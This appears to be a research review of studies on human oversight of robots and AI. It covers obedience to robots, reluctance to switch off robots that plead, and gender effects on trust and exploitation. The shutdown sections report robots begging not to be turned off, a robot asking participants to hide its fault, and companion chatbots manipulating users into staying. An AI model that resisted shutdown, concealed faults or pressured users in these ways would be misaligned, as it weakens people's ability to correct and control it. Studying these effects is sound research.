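The participants had all agreed to take part in a study that included the robot, so some may have kept working to help the researchers. In Manitoba the cover story encouraged this, because participants were told that they were helping the engineering department test its new robot. Cormier and colleagues noted that participants might transfer the robot's authority to a person behind it.

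Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?*, describe feedback from the Manitoba experiments that supports this view. Participants felt an obligation to the human experimenter but not to the robot. If so, the people who obeyed the robot must have had another reason, such as a commitment to the study. The computer server result also fits this view, since half of the server's participants obeyed even though it has no face or body to command respect.

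However, the university can't explain the difference in obedience to the man and the robot, because it backed both, so who gives the order clearly matters too. The study itself may account for the level of obedience that all the robots achieved, while a human in the room adds a personal obligation. To test this, researchers would need to deliver the same prods through a loudspeaker or a written notice.

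Physical presence may be part of what gives a human more authority. Schneeberger and colleagues had 60 women take instructions over video chat from either a woman or an animated female character. The 18 tasks grew more embarrassing, from showing a shoe to imitating a monkey and throwing a coffee cup on the floor. About 45% of participants completed all of them, and the two instructors were equally effective. The human instructor was also on a screen, which may have removed the advantage the man in Manitoba had. Haslam and colleagues report that the distance between participant and experimenter also affected obedience in Milgram's experiments.

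A university's prestige does not seem to be necessary for obedience. In *Doubting the power of prestige* (2025), Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues ran the shock procedure inside and outside a university, and presented it as either science or marketing. Neither change significantly affected obedience. But participants had still signed up for an organised study with someone in charge, so the result doesn't show that people will obey anyone. Haslam and colleagues found that obedience in Milgram's experiments depended on how legitimate, directive and consistent the experimenter was. A robot can easily be directive and consistent by repeating its script, but its legitimacy has to come from people.

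People sometimes obey a robot even when there is little sign that its authority is legitimate. In the field study *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams stationed a robot as a guard at the exit of a building. About 60% of people followed its instructions, although they had no information about its right to give them. Those who complied saw the robot as less aggressive than those who refused did. Passers-by may have assumed that whoever ran the building had put it there.

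More power can also make a robot less persuasive. In a 2021 experiment by Saunderson and Nejat, a robot tried to persuade people to change their answers in memory and attention tasks. It had more success as an equal than as a supervisor that controlled their rewards and penalties.

A hospital or warehouse robot would also have an institution behind it, so the laboratory is fairly realistic in this respect. If people obey the institution more than the machine, the institution could tell them that they may refuse, but that may not be enough when the machine keeps insisting. The Manitoba researchers told participants twice that they could refuse, and nearly half of those assigned to the robot still stayed to the end.

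### Switching off a robot that pleads

Switching a machine off is a simpler way to end an argument with it. *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people hesitate to do this. Participants spent eight minutes playing a puzzle game with iCat, a 38 cm robot with an expressive cat-like face. The robot gave either good or bad suggestions, and was either polite or pushy about them.

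According to the instructions, switching off the iCat robot would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told participants over a walkie-talkie to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on. Its speech slowed as they turned the dial that shut it down. All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off.

People took an average of 34.5 seconds to switch off the polite robot that gave good suggestions, compared with 11.8 seconds for the pushy one that gave bad suggestions. Bartneck and colleagues conclude that an intelligent, agreeable robot seems more alive. But they measured the time from the experimenter's instruction until the dial reached "off", so it included any time people spent listening to the robot beg. Only 8 to 11 people interacted with each version of the robot, and the researchers advise great care with the results.

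Every robot in that experiment begged, so the experiment can't show whether begging makes a difference. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues tested this with 85 people, nearly all students, in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018). Each spent about ten minutes alone with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden operator controlled the robot.

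In the social version of the conversation, Nao joked and talked about itself, claiming, for example, that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. In the functional version, it recorded the answer and moved on. The experimenter then told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For half of them, Nao cried out that it was scared and begged them not to.

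Thirteen of 43 people left the Nao robot on when it objected to being switched off, compared with 1 of 42 when it stayed silent. How friendly the robot had been in the earlier conversation had no significant effect on this choice.

Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two wondered whether the conversation might continue, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the objection; some gave more than one reason. Most of them were responding to feelings or wishes that the researchers had scripted.

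Those who did switch Nao off took different lengths of time to press the button:

| Average hesitation | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---:|---:|
| After a social conversation | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| After a functional conversation | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected people to hesitate longest after the social conversation. They suggest that people who had heard Nao talk about itself were already used to emotional remarks. After a functional conversation, the plea was Nao's first sign of feeling, and people may have needed time to reconcile it with their impression of a mere machine.

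This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. Times in the slowest group varied widely (a standard deviation of 15.4 seconds, compared with less than 5 in each of the other groups), so a few people may account for much of the difference. People who were keen on technology also hesitated longer after the functional conversation, perhaps because they were curious about what the robot would do next. The times exclude everyone who left the robot on, who were probably the most reluctant participants.

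A friendly conversation with Nao affected people's feelings more than their actions. They liked the robot better afterwards, and those who liked it better reported more stress after deciding whether to switch it off, but they did not hesitate longer.

Some of the difficulty was practical. Of the 71 people who tried to switch Nao off, 35 needed more than one attempt and 11 needed help from the experimenter, although all participants had seen the button and heard how it worked. In an emergency, a confusing switch could delay shutdown more than sympathy for the robot would.

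### An instruction against a plea

Leaving Nao on in that experiment was harmless, and the experimenter had only offered participants the option of switching it off. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) instead told 106 students beforehand to switch a Nao robot off after a task. When the students went to do so, the robot asked them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirty-five of them (33%) did not switch it off.

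This figure overstates defiance because it appears to include people who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do. The experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, assured undecided participants that switching the robot off would not harm it, and every session seems to have ended with the robot off. Many of these students had therefore paused to ask a person, which may be sensible when a machine does something unexpected, though less so if the machine is doing damage in the meantime.

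Some students had worked with the robot as equals, some had supervised it, and others had only talked to it. Their role made no significant difference to how many left it on, although supervisors were quicker to reject its request. Students were more likely to grant the request if they had more positive attitudes towards robots or felt tense or uncomfortable when they heard it. The experiment has no baseline because every student heard the request. However, only one person in Horstmann's study left a silent robot on, which suggests that few students would have done so without the request.

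All 38 of Bartneck's participants switched off their pleading robot. That would be almost impossible by chance if a third of people generally gave in to such pleas, so the situation must matter. Bartneck's participants received a direct instruction just before the robot begged, whereas Őrsi's received theirs before the task and Horstmann's had a choice. A clear, well-timed human instruction may be enough to overcome a plea, even when people believe the shutdown is permanent. This is a guess, because the robots and participants also differed between the studies.

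### Sympathy for machines without faces

A robot's shutdown can resemble a death even if the robot doesn't speak or look human. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm leaned in as if to watch. The students then switched it off. For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, and for the others, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors stopped.

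Everyone described the movement in human terms. Most of those who saw the abrupt stop interpreted it as the robot dying, while most of those who saw the gradual stop said it had gone to sleep. A gentler shutdown could therefore make people less reluctant to use the switch. But the gradual stop also made the arm seem more likeable, intelligent and alive, and in Bartneck's experiment people hesitated longer to switch off robots that were more intelligent and agreeable. Oberlender and Erel studied a single shutdown, so they could not test whether people would switch the arm off faster or slower the next time.

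Physical presence seems to increase sympathy. For *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?* (2015), Seo, Geiskkovitch and colleagues had 39 people play Sudoku with a Nao robot that gradually began to twitch, stutter and talk nonsense. The robot said it had a computer virus and was afraid of losing its memory if someone fixed it. A bored-looking researcher then came in and pressed a reset button, and the robot introduced itself to the participant as if they had never met.

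Participants rated how strongly they felt 24 emotions, such as concern and sadness, for a total between 24 and 120. The average was 66 for a physical robot, 55 for an animated copy on a screen, and 56 for a copy that appeared on screen to be standing on the real table. The average was also 55 in a separate check with a physical robot that didn't fall ill or lose its memory. People may therefore have felt little or no extra sympathy for the simulated robots.

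The two comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear because both seem to use the same 12 people with the ailing physical robot. The average and spread of that group's scores are identical in both. If those people happened to be unusually soft-hearted, both differences would be too large. Another weakness is that the simulated robots looked smaller and made no motor noise.

Participants only watched the reset, so the study measures sympathy rather than willingness to switch a robot off. The robot also asked participants who wanted to fetch the researcher not to mention the virus, which is more relevant to oversight. Counting how many complied would have shown whether sympathy can lead people to conceal a fault.

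### Chatbots that object to goodbyes

The closest recent tests with chatbots concern leaving a conversation, a much weaker act than shutting a system down. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had a GPT model play the user of several companion apps. The model said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers examined each chatbot's reply. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others ignored the goodbye or described the chatbot physically holding the user back.

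Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reports that five of the six companies' chatbots used such tactics. All six types of tactic made people stay longer and send more messages than in control conversations. Some participants felt guilty, but others felt angry or creeped out. People may stay to argue with a chatbot, so the extra messages don't by themselves show sympathy. Still, the result shows that a machine with no body or face can delay people's departure.

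A long relationship with an AI system may make switching it off harder than a ten-minute experiment can show. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) quotes a user of the companion app Replika who struggled over deleting a chatbot that had said it would be alone. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analysed discussions of such losses in five Reddit communities. People's reactions depended partly on how human they thought the companion was, whether the loss seemed final, and who had caused it. People who post about losing a chatbot are probably among the most attached, so the discussions can't show how common these feelings are. But they suggest that a company that shuts down a popular system could face opposition from its users.

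### Does seeming conscious make a system harder to control?

These findings are relevant to a dispute about machines that appear to have feelings. *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) reports on a study in which AI models seemed increasingly to behave as though they were sentient. Even if a system were not conscious, users who believed it could suffer might hesitate to switch it off or object when others did.

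Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, made a version of this argument in a 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He worries mainly that people will mistake an imitation of consciousness for the real thing and campaign for AI rights and welfare. He wants companies to avoid building systems that seem conscious.

In Horstmann's experiment, a scripted plea raised the share of people who left a robot on from 2% to 30%, which supports part of the argument. Beliefs about minds may also affect whether people switch a robot off. Őrsi and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Spatola in which people who saw the mind as separate from the body were more likely to switch off a protesting robot, while those who thought a computer could in principle have a mind were less likely to. But sympathy doesn't always stop people from switching a robot off, since all of Bartneck's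 participants did so even when the robot begged.

Suleyman has since made a second argument, that models will become very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters. TechSpot (2026), in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, reports that he considers protecting model welfare "very dangerous" for this reason. Experiments on human sympathy can't test this claim, which depends on how models behave after such training.

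Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it is highly uncertain whether they have moral status. It has nevertheless banned users from sustained and needless cruelty towards them, according to *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026). The ban covers only extreme cases and exempts research. Anthropic also says that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, so it evidently considers concern for a model's welfare compatible with control over the model. Anthropic and Suleyman disagree about whether training can reliably achieve both.

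Others who take model welfare seriously object that Suleyman's argument is about the consequences of a belief, not whether it is true. If a machine could suffer, its suffering would matter even if it made the machine harder to control. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future. They want companies to assess their systems for signs of consciousness, and warn against both ignoring real interests and attributing interests to systems that have none.

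Someone who thinks a machine might be conscious can still support switching it off. Bartneck's participants believed they were erasing a personality forever, but people can also stop a system and keep its memory intact. If the system did have interests, a reversible stop would probably harm them much less than deletion would.

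## Does a feminine or masculine presentation make an AI more credible or persuasive?

In the largest experiments, people found male and female machines about equally credible and persuasive overall. Some studies found an advantage for one gender, but often only for certain tasks or users.

The question matters for oversight because a company can easily change an assistant's gender presentation. Giving the assistant a new voice doesn't change how often it is right, so any trust gained from the new voice is unwarranted.

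### How people assign a gender to a machine

Body shape is one cue to a machine's gender, and people associate security work with masculine-bodied robots (Grassini et al., 2026). A written gender label may be enough to change how people treat an AI, including whether they cooperate with it, according to a study co-author in Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI*.

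People also assign a gender to AI systems that have no deliberate gender cues. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) notes that they infer it from the system's language style, voice and apparent role. In five studies with 1,552 people, Wong and Kim (2023) found that participants were more likely to see ChatGPT as male than female, whether they used rating scales or gave it a name. This tendency could reverse when the researchers emphasized the chatbot's ability to give emotional support.

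The situation also affects which gender people think a machine should have. In *How Can I Help You?*, Pinelli, Sarda and Bry asked people about genderless chatbots on commercial websites. Participants thought the chatbot should be more masculine in stereotypically male situations and more feminine in stereotypically female ones.

People assign a gender to a robot themselves, so they may not see the one the experimenter intended. *People's Perceptions of Gendered Robots Performing Gender Stereotypical Tasks* (Neuteboom and de Graaf, 2021) used pictures of the humanoid robot Pepper with either a blue tie and the name Alexander or a pink scarf and the name Alexandra. Twelve people rated the two versions on a nine-point scale from mostly male to mostly female. The robot with the scarf averaged 7.67 and the one with the tie averaged 5.56, which is still on the female side, so the experiment compared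 a very feminine robot with a slightly feminine one.

### Computer voices and the stereotype-fit hypothesis

The research began with *Are Machines Gender Neutral?* (Nass, Moon and Green, 1997), an experiment in which 40 people worked with computers that spoke in a male or female voice and gave no other sign of gender. One computer taught the participants and another evaluated its teaching. The researchers did not pretend that the voices belonged to a person.

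"Are Machines Gender Neutral?" (Nass, Moon and Green, 1997) tested whether people apply three gender stereotypes to computers with voices, and found evidence of each. Praise carried more weight when it came from a male-voiced computer. When the computer had the dominant role of evaluator, participants judged it more harshly if its voice was female. They also thought the female-voiced computer was a better teacher of love and relationships, and the male-voiced one a better teacher of computers.

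Nass and his colleagues concluded that gender stereotypes are so deeply ingrained that people apply them even to machines. But forty people is a small sample for three separate claims. Heyselaar also repeated another classic experiment from this research programme, on politeness towards computers, with a much larger group and did not reproduce the original finding.

The third result gave rise to the stereotype-fit hypothesis, which holds that people trust a machine more when its apparent gender matches the task. On this account, a cue such as a voice leads people to assign the machine a gender, which brings stereotypes to mind, chiefly that women are warm and men are competent. People then compare these traits with what the task seems to need. They should therefore trust a feminine machine more than a masculine one as a carer, and less as an engineer.

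The hypothesis does not predict that people will trust one gender more overall. If a matching gender raises trust as much as a mismatched one lowers it, an experiment that averages over tasks will find no difference between male and female machines, even though gender affects trust in every task. Researchers therefore need to test both genders on both kinds of task and compare average trust in the two matching combinations with average trust in the two mismatched ones.

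### Tests of stereotype fit

In *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine AI Conversational Assistants*, Videira and DeAndrea (2026) had participants evaluate assistants that appeared female or male and performed a stereotypically feminine or masculine task. Credibility consisted of competence, trustworthiness and goodwill. The match between gender and task affected the credibility of feminine assistants but not masculine ones, which was half of the predicted pattern.

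Participants did not prefer female assistants overall. They found assistants that they saw as very feminine the most credible on feminine tasks and the least credible on masculine ones. The credibility of assistants that they saw as masculine did not depend on the task.

The asymmetry may arise because people treat a masculine machine as the default, as they seem to with ChatGPT, and so notice gender mainly when it is feminine. If so, a very feminine presentation is risky, especially for a general-purpose assistant that may help with both poems and tax returns. But the result depends on how feminine each participant thought the assistant was as well as which version they saw. People who perceive strong femininity in a machine may also hold stronger stereotypes, so making an assistant more feminine might not affect everyone the same way.

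Neuteboom and de Graaf found no sign of fit. They showed each of 89 people one of the two pictures of Pepper with a description of its work in a hospital. In the analytical version, the robot studied medical data and suggested treatments. In the social version, it listened to patients with chronic illnesses and offered emotional support. Participants rated their trust in the robot's capacity and in its morality on seven-point scales.

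| Trust in the robot's capacity | Analytical task | Social task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Male robot (tie) | 5.09 | 4.70 |
| Female robot (scarf) | 4.90 | 4.46 |

The matching combinations (a male robot on the analytical task and a female one on the social task) average 4.78, and the mismatched ones average 4.80. Participants trusted the robot more on the analytical task than on the social task, whatever its gender, and this was the only significant difference. Moral trust did not differ significantly by gender, task or the combination of the two.

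The experiment was inconclusive. With about 22 people per combination, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more between matching and mismatched robots. The tie was also a poor male cue. Still, the averages don't suggest an effect that a larger sample would have confirmed.

Bryant and colleagues (2020) asked about a range of occupations and also found that a humanoid robot's gender made no significant difference to people's trust in its competence. The robot's perceived competence in the occupation predicted trust better than its gender or the participant's gender did.

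The hypothesis also fails in *Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI?*, a recent pair of experiments on influence. In the first, participants made decisions with a human or AI partner presented as male or female. They accepted less influence from women than from men, as in earlier sociological research, but as much from a female AI as from a male AI or a man. The second experiment found no effect of the AI's gender in either of two types of task.

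The task revealed a bias against women when the partners were human, so the lack of a similar bias against female AI can't simply mean that the method was too crude to detect one. People may see an AI first as a machine and give little weight to its gender when they decide whether to listen to it.

### Household robots with and without a human form

Trust in household robots likewise seems to depend more on human form than on gender. *Physical anthropomorphism (but not gender presentation) influences trust in household robots* (Holbrook, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on whether people would trust a robot with their belongings, their private information and the care of children or pets. Krishnamurthy's dissertation, *The Impact of Anthropomorphism on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), seems to describe the same experiments in detail.

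Participants in the first experiment watched a video of RoboThespian, the life-sized humanoid that also appeared in the drone experiments. It introduced itself as a household robot that could clean, cook, guard the home and babysit. One version, called Graham, had a male face and voice, and another, called Rachel, had a female face and voice. The third had no face, no name and a flat synthetic voice. The gestures and camera cuts were identical in all three versions.

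The analysis included 480 Americans. Average trust in the robot was 4.84 out of 7 for looking after objects, which covered chores such as cooking and laundry, and 2.72 for looking after people and pets. Neither average differed significantly between the three versions of the robot. The only difference was that the male robot seemed more alive than the faceless one.

The second experiment repeated the first with 486 people, added questions about credit card details and other sensitive information, and kept a picture of the robot on the screen in case participants had forgotten what it looked like. The robot's gender again made no significant difference to any kind of trust. The difference the first experiment had found in how alive the robots seemed also disappeared.

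These results are evidence against both stereotype fit and an overall preference. Babysitting is a stereotypically feminine task, yet participants were no more willing to leave living creatures with Rachel than with Graham. They also rated the two robots as about equally dominant and equally nurturing, so the face, voice and name together did not bring the stereotypes to mind. People may stereotype robots less readily than Nass supposed, or a minute of video with a visibly mechanical body may have made gender seem unimportant.

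One exploratory analysis showed a different pattern. Among people who saw the male robot, those who expected automated systems to be nearly perfect were especially likely to trust it with objects and information. This link was stronger for the male robot than for the faceless one, while the female robot showed no such difference from the faceless one. Krishnamurthy tested many such combinations, so one or two would probably look significant by chance.

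The third experiment added a robot without a human shape. Participants trusted it less with objects, information and living creatures than they trusted the humanoids. They found it less intelligent and less likeable, which statistically accounted for the lower trust with objects and information. They also found it less alive, and this and its lower likeability accounted for the lower trust in it to care for living creatures.

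People trusted the non-humanoid robot less even with information. Its lack of hands might make it worse at laundry, but keeping a password safe makes no physical demands, as Holbrook and colleagues argue in a passage quoted in The Debrief's *Would You Trust a Robot with Your Secrets?*, so physical ability can't fully explain the difference. The same questionnaires found no effect of a male or female face, though they were sensitive enough to detect an effect of human form. Participants were answering about a robot they saw in a video and would never have in their home.

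### A robot that asked for donations

*Persuasive Robotics* (Siegel, 2009) measured donations because ratings might miss an influence that people are unaware of or don't want to admit. Visitors to the Museum of Science in Boston received five one-dollar bills for taking part in a study. A humanoid robot then explained to each visitor how it worked and asked for a donation to research at the MIT Media Lab. Visitors could keep whatever they did not give.

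The comparison of robot genders included 87 visitors, 49 men and 38 women. Only the robot's voice changed, from a recording of a man to a recording of a woman.

| Average donation | Male voice | Female voice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Men | $1.96 | $2.78 |
| Women | $2.61 | $2.47 |

None of these differences in the amount given was significant. Siegel also compared how often visitors gave anything at all. Men did so significantly more often for the female voice, while women showed no clear preference. Men also rated the female-voiced robot as more trustworthy. Each sex rated the robot of the opposite sex as more credible.

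Most of the preference for a robot of the opposite sex came from the men, although the study is often cited as evidence that people in general have this preference. The design also weakens the evidence. Siegel used one speaker of each sex, so visitors may have responded to something else about those two voices, such as their warmth. Visitors could hear the robot while they filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so the researchers tended to run one voice for long stretches, sometimes a whole day, to keep each visitor from hearing both. Differences between the voices may therefore reflect differences between the visitors on different days, such as how generous they were. With seven outcomes and several ways of dividing up the visitors, some significant results were also likely by chance.

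### Asking a robot for advice

Ghazali, Ham and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction*, used a stronger cue and a behavioural measure closer to reliance. Seventy-two people played a game in which they made ten choices to mix a drink for an alien. Choosing an ingredient themselves cost one credit, asking a robot adviser cost two, and each right answer earned four. The researchers measured trusting behaviour by how often people asked the robot for help.

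The adviser was SociBot, a robot head with a projected face. Its face and voice matched the participant's own gender for half of the participants and were of the opposite gender for the others. All participants recognised the intended gender. Ghazali and colleagues also varied the robot's expression by turning its eyebrows and lips either up, which people tend to find trustworthy in a human face, or down.

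Matching the adviser's gender to the participant's made no difference to reported trust (*p* = 0.98) or to requests for help (*p* = 0.76). Participants asked a female adviser for help slightly more often than a male one (5.03 times against 4.59), a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Turning up the corners of the robot's mouth increased requests for help more, from 4.25 to 5.31, and raised trust from 4.38 to 5.29 out of 7.

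Participants wrote down more negative thoughts about an adviser of the opposite gender than about one of their own (an average of 0.69 against 0.31), a difference at the edge of significance. There was no difference in anger or in overall reactance, meaning resistance to pressure. The results therefore only partly support the abstract's claim that people felt more reactance towards an opposite-gender adviser. The adviser did put pressure on players, bluntly telling them that they were "obliged" to pick a certain option.

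### Taking on a hard task with a robot partner

Two experiments in China found a clearer advantage for a female robot. Zhu, Su and Zheng (2025), in *Gendered anthropomorphism in human–robot interaction*, asked 169 students to imagine working as a technician at a company that checks information for banks. The company had one month to do a job that normally takes several. The students saw a picture of the robot that would help them, either Erica, a very human-like female android, or Eric, a male counterpart that the researchers designed to look equally human.

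In the first experiment, willingness to accept the job averaged 6.31 on a nine-point scale with the robot Erica and 5.41 with the robot Eric, a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations. In the second experiment, which had 130 participants according to the abstract, students prepared to solve 20 difficult visual puzzles with suggestions from one of the same robots. Willingness was again higher with Erica, averaging 6.83 against 6.09 with Eric. The students also rated Erica more trustworthy than Eric, but not more capable or attractive.

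Zhu and colleagues describe the second experiment as behavioural, but its main outcome was another rating, which students gave before they started the puzzles. The researchers did not collect data on how well the students performed. They conclude that trust explains why students were more willing to work with Erica, but the students rated their trust only after the task. Their trust could have resulted from how the session went, or from having agreed to it willingly.

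A more basic problem is that one class saw Erica and the other saw Eric, so any difference between the classes, such as a more encouraging teacher or an exam that week, would look like an effect of the robot's gender. The second experiment used the same arrangement. Its group sizes (75 and 85) add up to 160, not 130.

Even if the effect is real, it is unclear whether it supports the stereotype-fit hypothesis. Zhu and colleagues predicted the effect, reasoning that people prefer female voices and personas in assistants. But checking financial data and solving visual puzzles are analytical tasks, so the same hypothesis could also have been used to predict a male advantage. Unless researchers decide in advance whether fit depends on the assistant's role or the task's subject matter, the hypothesis can explain almost any result.

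### Political persuasion by phone

In the largest experiment, reported in *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people talked by phone with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their minds about an assigned political topic. The agents all used the same prompt but were randomly given a male or female voice. This separates the effect of voice from the effect of arguing style, since men and women tend to differ in both.

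The female and male voices were equally persuasive overall. If the two groups were about the same size, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so any general advantage for one voice must be very small. But female voices, unlike male voices, were less persuasive when they took political positions that conflict with gender stereotypes.

This resembles Videira and DeAndrea's finding, since in both cases the mismatch hurt only the feminine machine. Two independent results with the same asymmetry make it more plausible that fit matters for feminine systems. But arguing for a political position differs from doing a task, and people may react to a woman's voice arguing for military spending for reasons unrelated to how competent it seems.

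### Why the results disagree

Weak cues could explain some of the null results. A tie on a feminine-looking robot, for example, probably wouldn't evoke stereotypes about men. But the studies that found an effect were not consistently the ones with stronger cues. Siegel changed only the voice and found some differences, while participants in Ghazali's game always recognised the adviser's gender but ignored it. Graham and Rachel differed in face, voice and name, and people trusted them equally.

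Realism may matter more than the number of cues. The phone agents sounded like people, and callers could not see a mechanical body. Female voices were at a disadvantage in those calls, whereas people accepted as much influence from a "female" AI partner as from a "male" one. If people apply gender stereotypes only when a machine seems human enough, more realistic synthetic voices could make the stereotypes stronger. Nobody has tested this directly by having voices that differ in both realism and gender deliver the same arguments.

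Whether a study measured ratings or behaviour explains less than one might expect. In the museum, men's ratings and donations both favoured the female voice, and in Ghazali's game neither trust ratings nor requests for help depended on gender. The behavioural measures are also weak evidence about oversight. The choice to donate had no wrong answer, and players in the alien game did not learn which choices were right until the end. An experimenter would need to give people bad advice in both voices to find out whether they question one of them less.

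Sample size accounts for much more. The table shows the smallest difference between two groups, in standard deviations, that each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting. The figures are approximate and assume equal-sized groups where the sizes are unclear.

| Experiment | People | Detectable difference | Overall effect of gender |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| *The Sound of Persuasion* | 4,300 | 0.1 | None |
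| Krishnamurthy, second experiment | 486 | 0.3 | None |
| Krishnamurthy, first experiment | 480 | 0.3 | None |
| Zhu and colleagues, first experiment | 169 | 0.4 | More willingness with the female robot |
| Zhu and colleagues, second experiment | 130 | 0.5 | More willingness with the female robot |
| Neuteboom and de Graaf | 89 | 0.6 | None |
| Siegel | 87 | 0.6 | More frequent donations to the female robot, but no difference in amount |
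| Ghazali and colleagues | 72 | 0.7 | None on trust |

The three largest experiments found no overall effect. If female robots generally had an advantage as large as the one in Zhu's first experiment, the household experiments would almost certainly have detected it. The smaller experiments that found no effect are much less informative, since they could easily have missed a moderate one. Those that did find an effect also deserve less confidence, since small studies tend to overestimate the effects they find.

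The user's own gender could still matter. If men trusted female machines more and women trusted male machines more by the same amount, the two effects would cancel out, and an experiment of any size that reported only the average would miss them. The museum ratings are tentative evidence of such a pattern. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* also mentions research in which male users preferred a feminine voice assistant to a masculine one when the assistant apologised for an error.

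Other evidence counts against it. Ghazali tested matching directly and found no effect on trust. In *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*, Goodman studied voice assistants that advised people on medical symptoms and found that a match between the user's gender and the assistant's did not predict trust. How similar users felt the assistant was to them did predict trust, and that feeling evidently depends on more than gender.

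The preference in the museum also depended on whether the robot offered a handshake. In a further analysis of 197 visitors, the robot held out its hand to some of them at the end of its talk. People gave more to the robot of the opposite sex when there was no handshake, but this reversed when there was one. The reversal appeared only among visitors who were alone. People with companions gave more after a handshake, whichever voice the robot had. Perhaps an outstretched hand makes an encounter with the opposite sex awkward when nobody else is there. But some of the groups in this analysis had as few as six people, and a pattern that changes with both the handshake and the presence of companions could easily be noise.

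Ghazali and colleagues suggest that designers could give a persuasive robot the same gender as its user, while Siegel's main results would support the opposite gender, at least for men. Because the effects are so unstable, designers have little reason to base a robot's gender on the user's.

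## Do people exploit, reward or abuse machines differently by apparent gender?

A machine's apparent gender may change how people treat it, even if it barely changes how persuasive they find it. In one experiment, people expected more cooperation from partners labelled female, and in another they paid a female-looking assistant less than a male-looking one. The evidence about abuse is much weaker. Critics argue that users insult feminine voice assistants and then carry the habit over to women, but few experiments have tested either claim.

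### A game that separates exploitation from distrust

In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people in the United Kingdom play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player scored 70 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperating partner scored 100. The points were worth real money, so a player who expected their partner to cooperate could earn more by defecting.

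People can defect out of greed or out of fear that their partner will defect. To distinguish these motives, Bazazi and colleagues asked participants to predict their partner's move. Someone who defects while expecting cooperation is exploiting the partner, while someone who defects expecting defection is showing distrust, although a selfish player who would have defected anyway looks the same.

Each participant played one round with each of eight partners. A label described the partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. In fact, a computer chose every partner's move at random, so the partners differed only in their labels.

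| Partner's label | Cooperation with "humans" | Cooperation with "AI" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |

Across human and AI partners, participants cooperated with 58.6% of those labelled female and 39.7% of those labelled male. Both men and women favoured partners labelled female. Among AI partners, women cooperated with 61% of those labelled female and 44% of those labelled male, while men cooperated with 48% and 36%.

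People cooperated with human and AI partners at similar rates (50.7% and 47.8%, not a significant difference), but their reasons for defecting differed more. Exploitation accounted for 41.1% of defections against AI and 29.9% of those against humans. Bazazi and colleagues suggest that gender labels made the AI seem more human, which would explain why people cooperated with it more than in earlier studies. But participants treated AI and human partners almost identically even when the partners identified with no gender, so the explanation needs to be tested with unlabelled partners.

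According to the abstract, people exploited female-labelled AI and distrusted male-labelled AI more than humans with the same labels. The results support the claim about exploitation. Exploitation was most prevalent with female-labelled AI, and participants cooperated with it significantly less than with female-labelled humans (*p* = 0.038), though this was one of four such comparisons and would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

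The results contradict the second claim, because participants distrusted male-labelled AI slightly less than male-labelled humans. They defected slightly more often against male-labelled humans (60.9%) than against male-labelled AI (59.7%), and distrust was behind more of the defections against those humans than against any other partner. LMU's *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI*, a press release from one of the universities involved, describes the two levels of distrust as comparable, which is closer to the data.

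### Why female-labelled partners met with more exploitation

It may seem odd that people cooperated most with female-labelled partners and also exploited them most. The published percentages explain this once we convert them into shares of all decisions, again combining humans and AI:

| Participant's decision | Female-labelled partner | Male-labelled partner |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cooperated, expecting cooperation | 52.9% | 29.0% |
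| Cooperated, expecting defection | 5.7% | 10.7% |
| Defected, expecting cooperation (exploitation) | 20.1% | 11.1% |
| Defected, expecting defection (distrust) | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Participants expected 73% of female-labelled partners to cooperate, but only 40% of male-labelled ones. They exploited about 28% of the partners they expected to cooperate, whether the label was female or male. The female label therefore gave people more chances to exploit a partner they expected to cooperate, but didn't make them more willing to do so.

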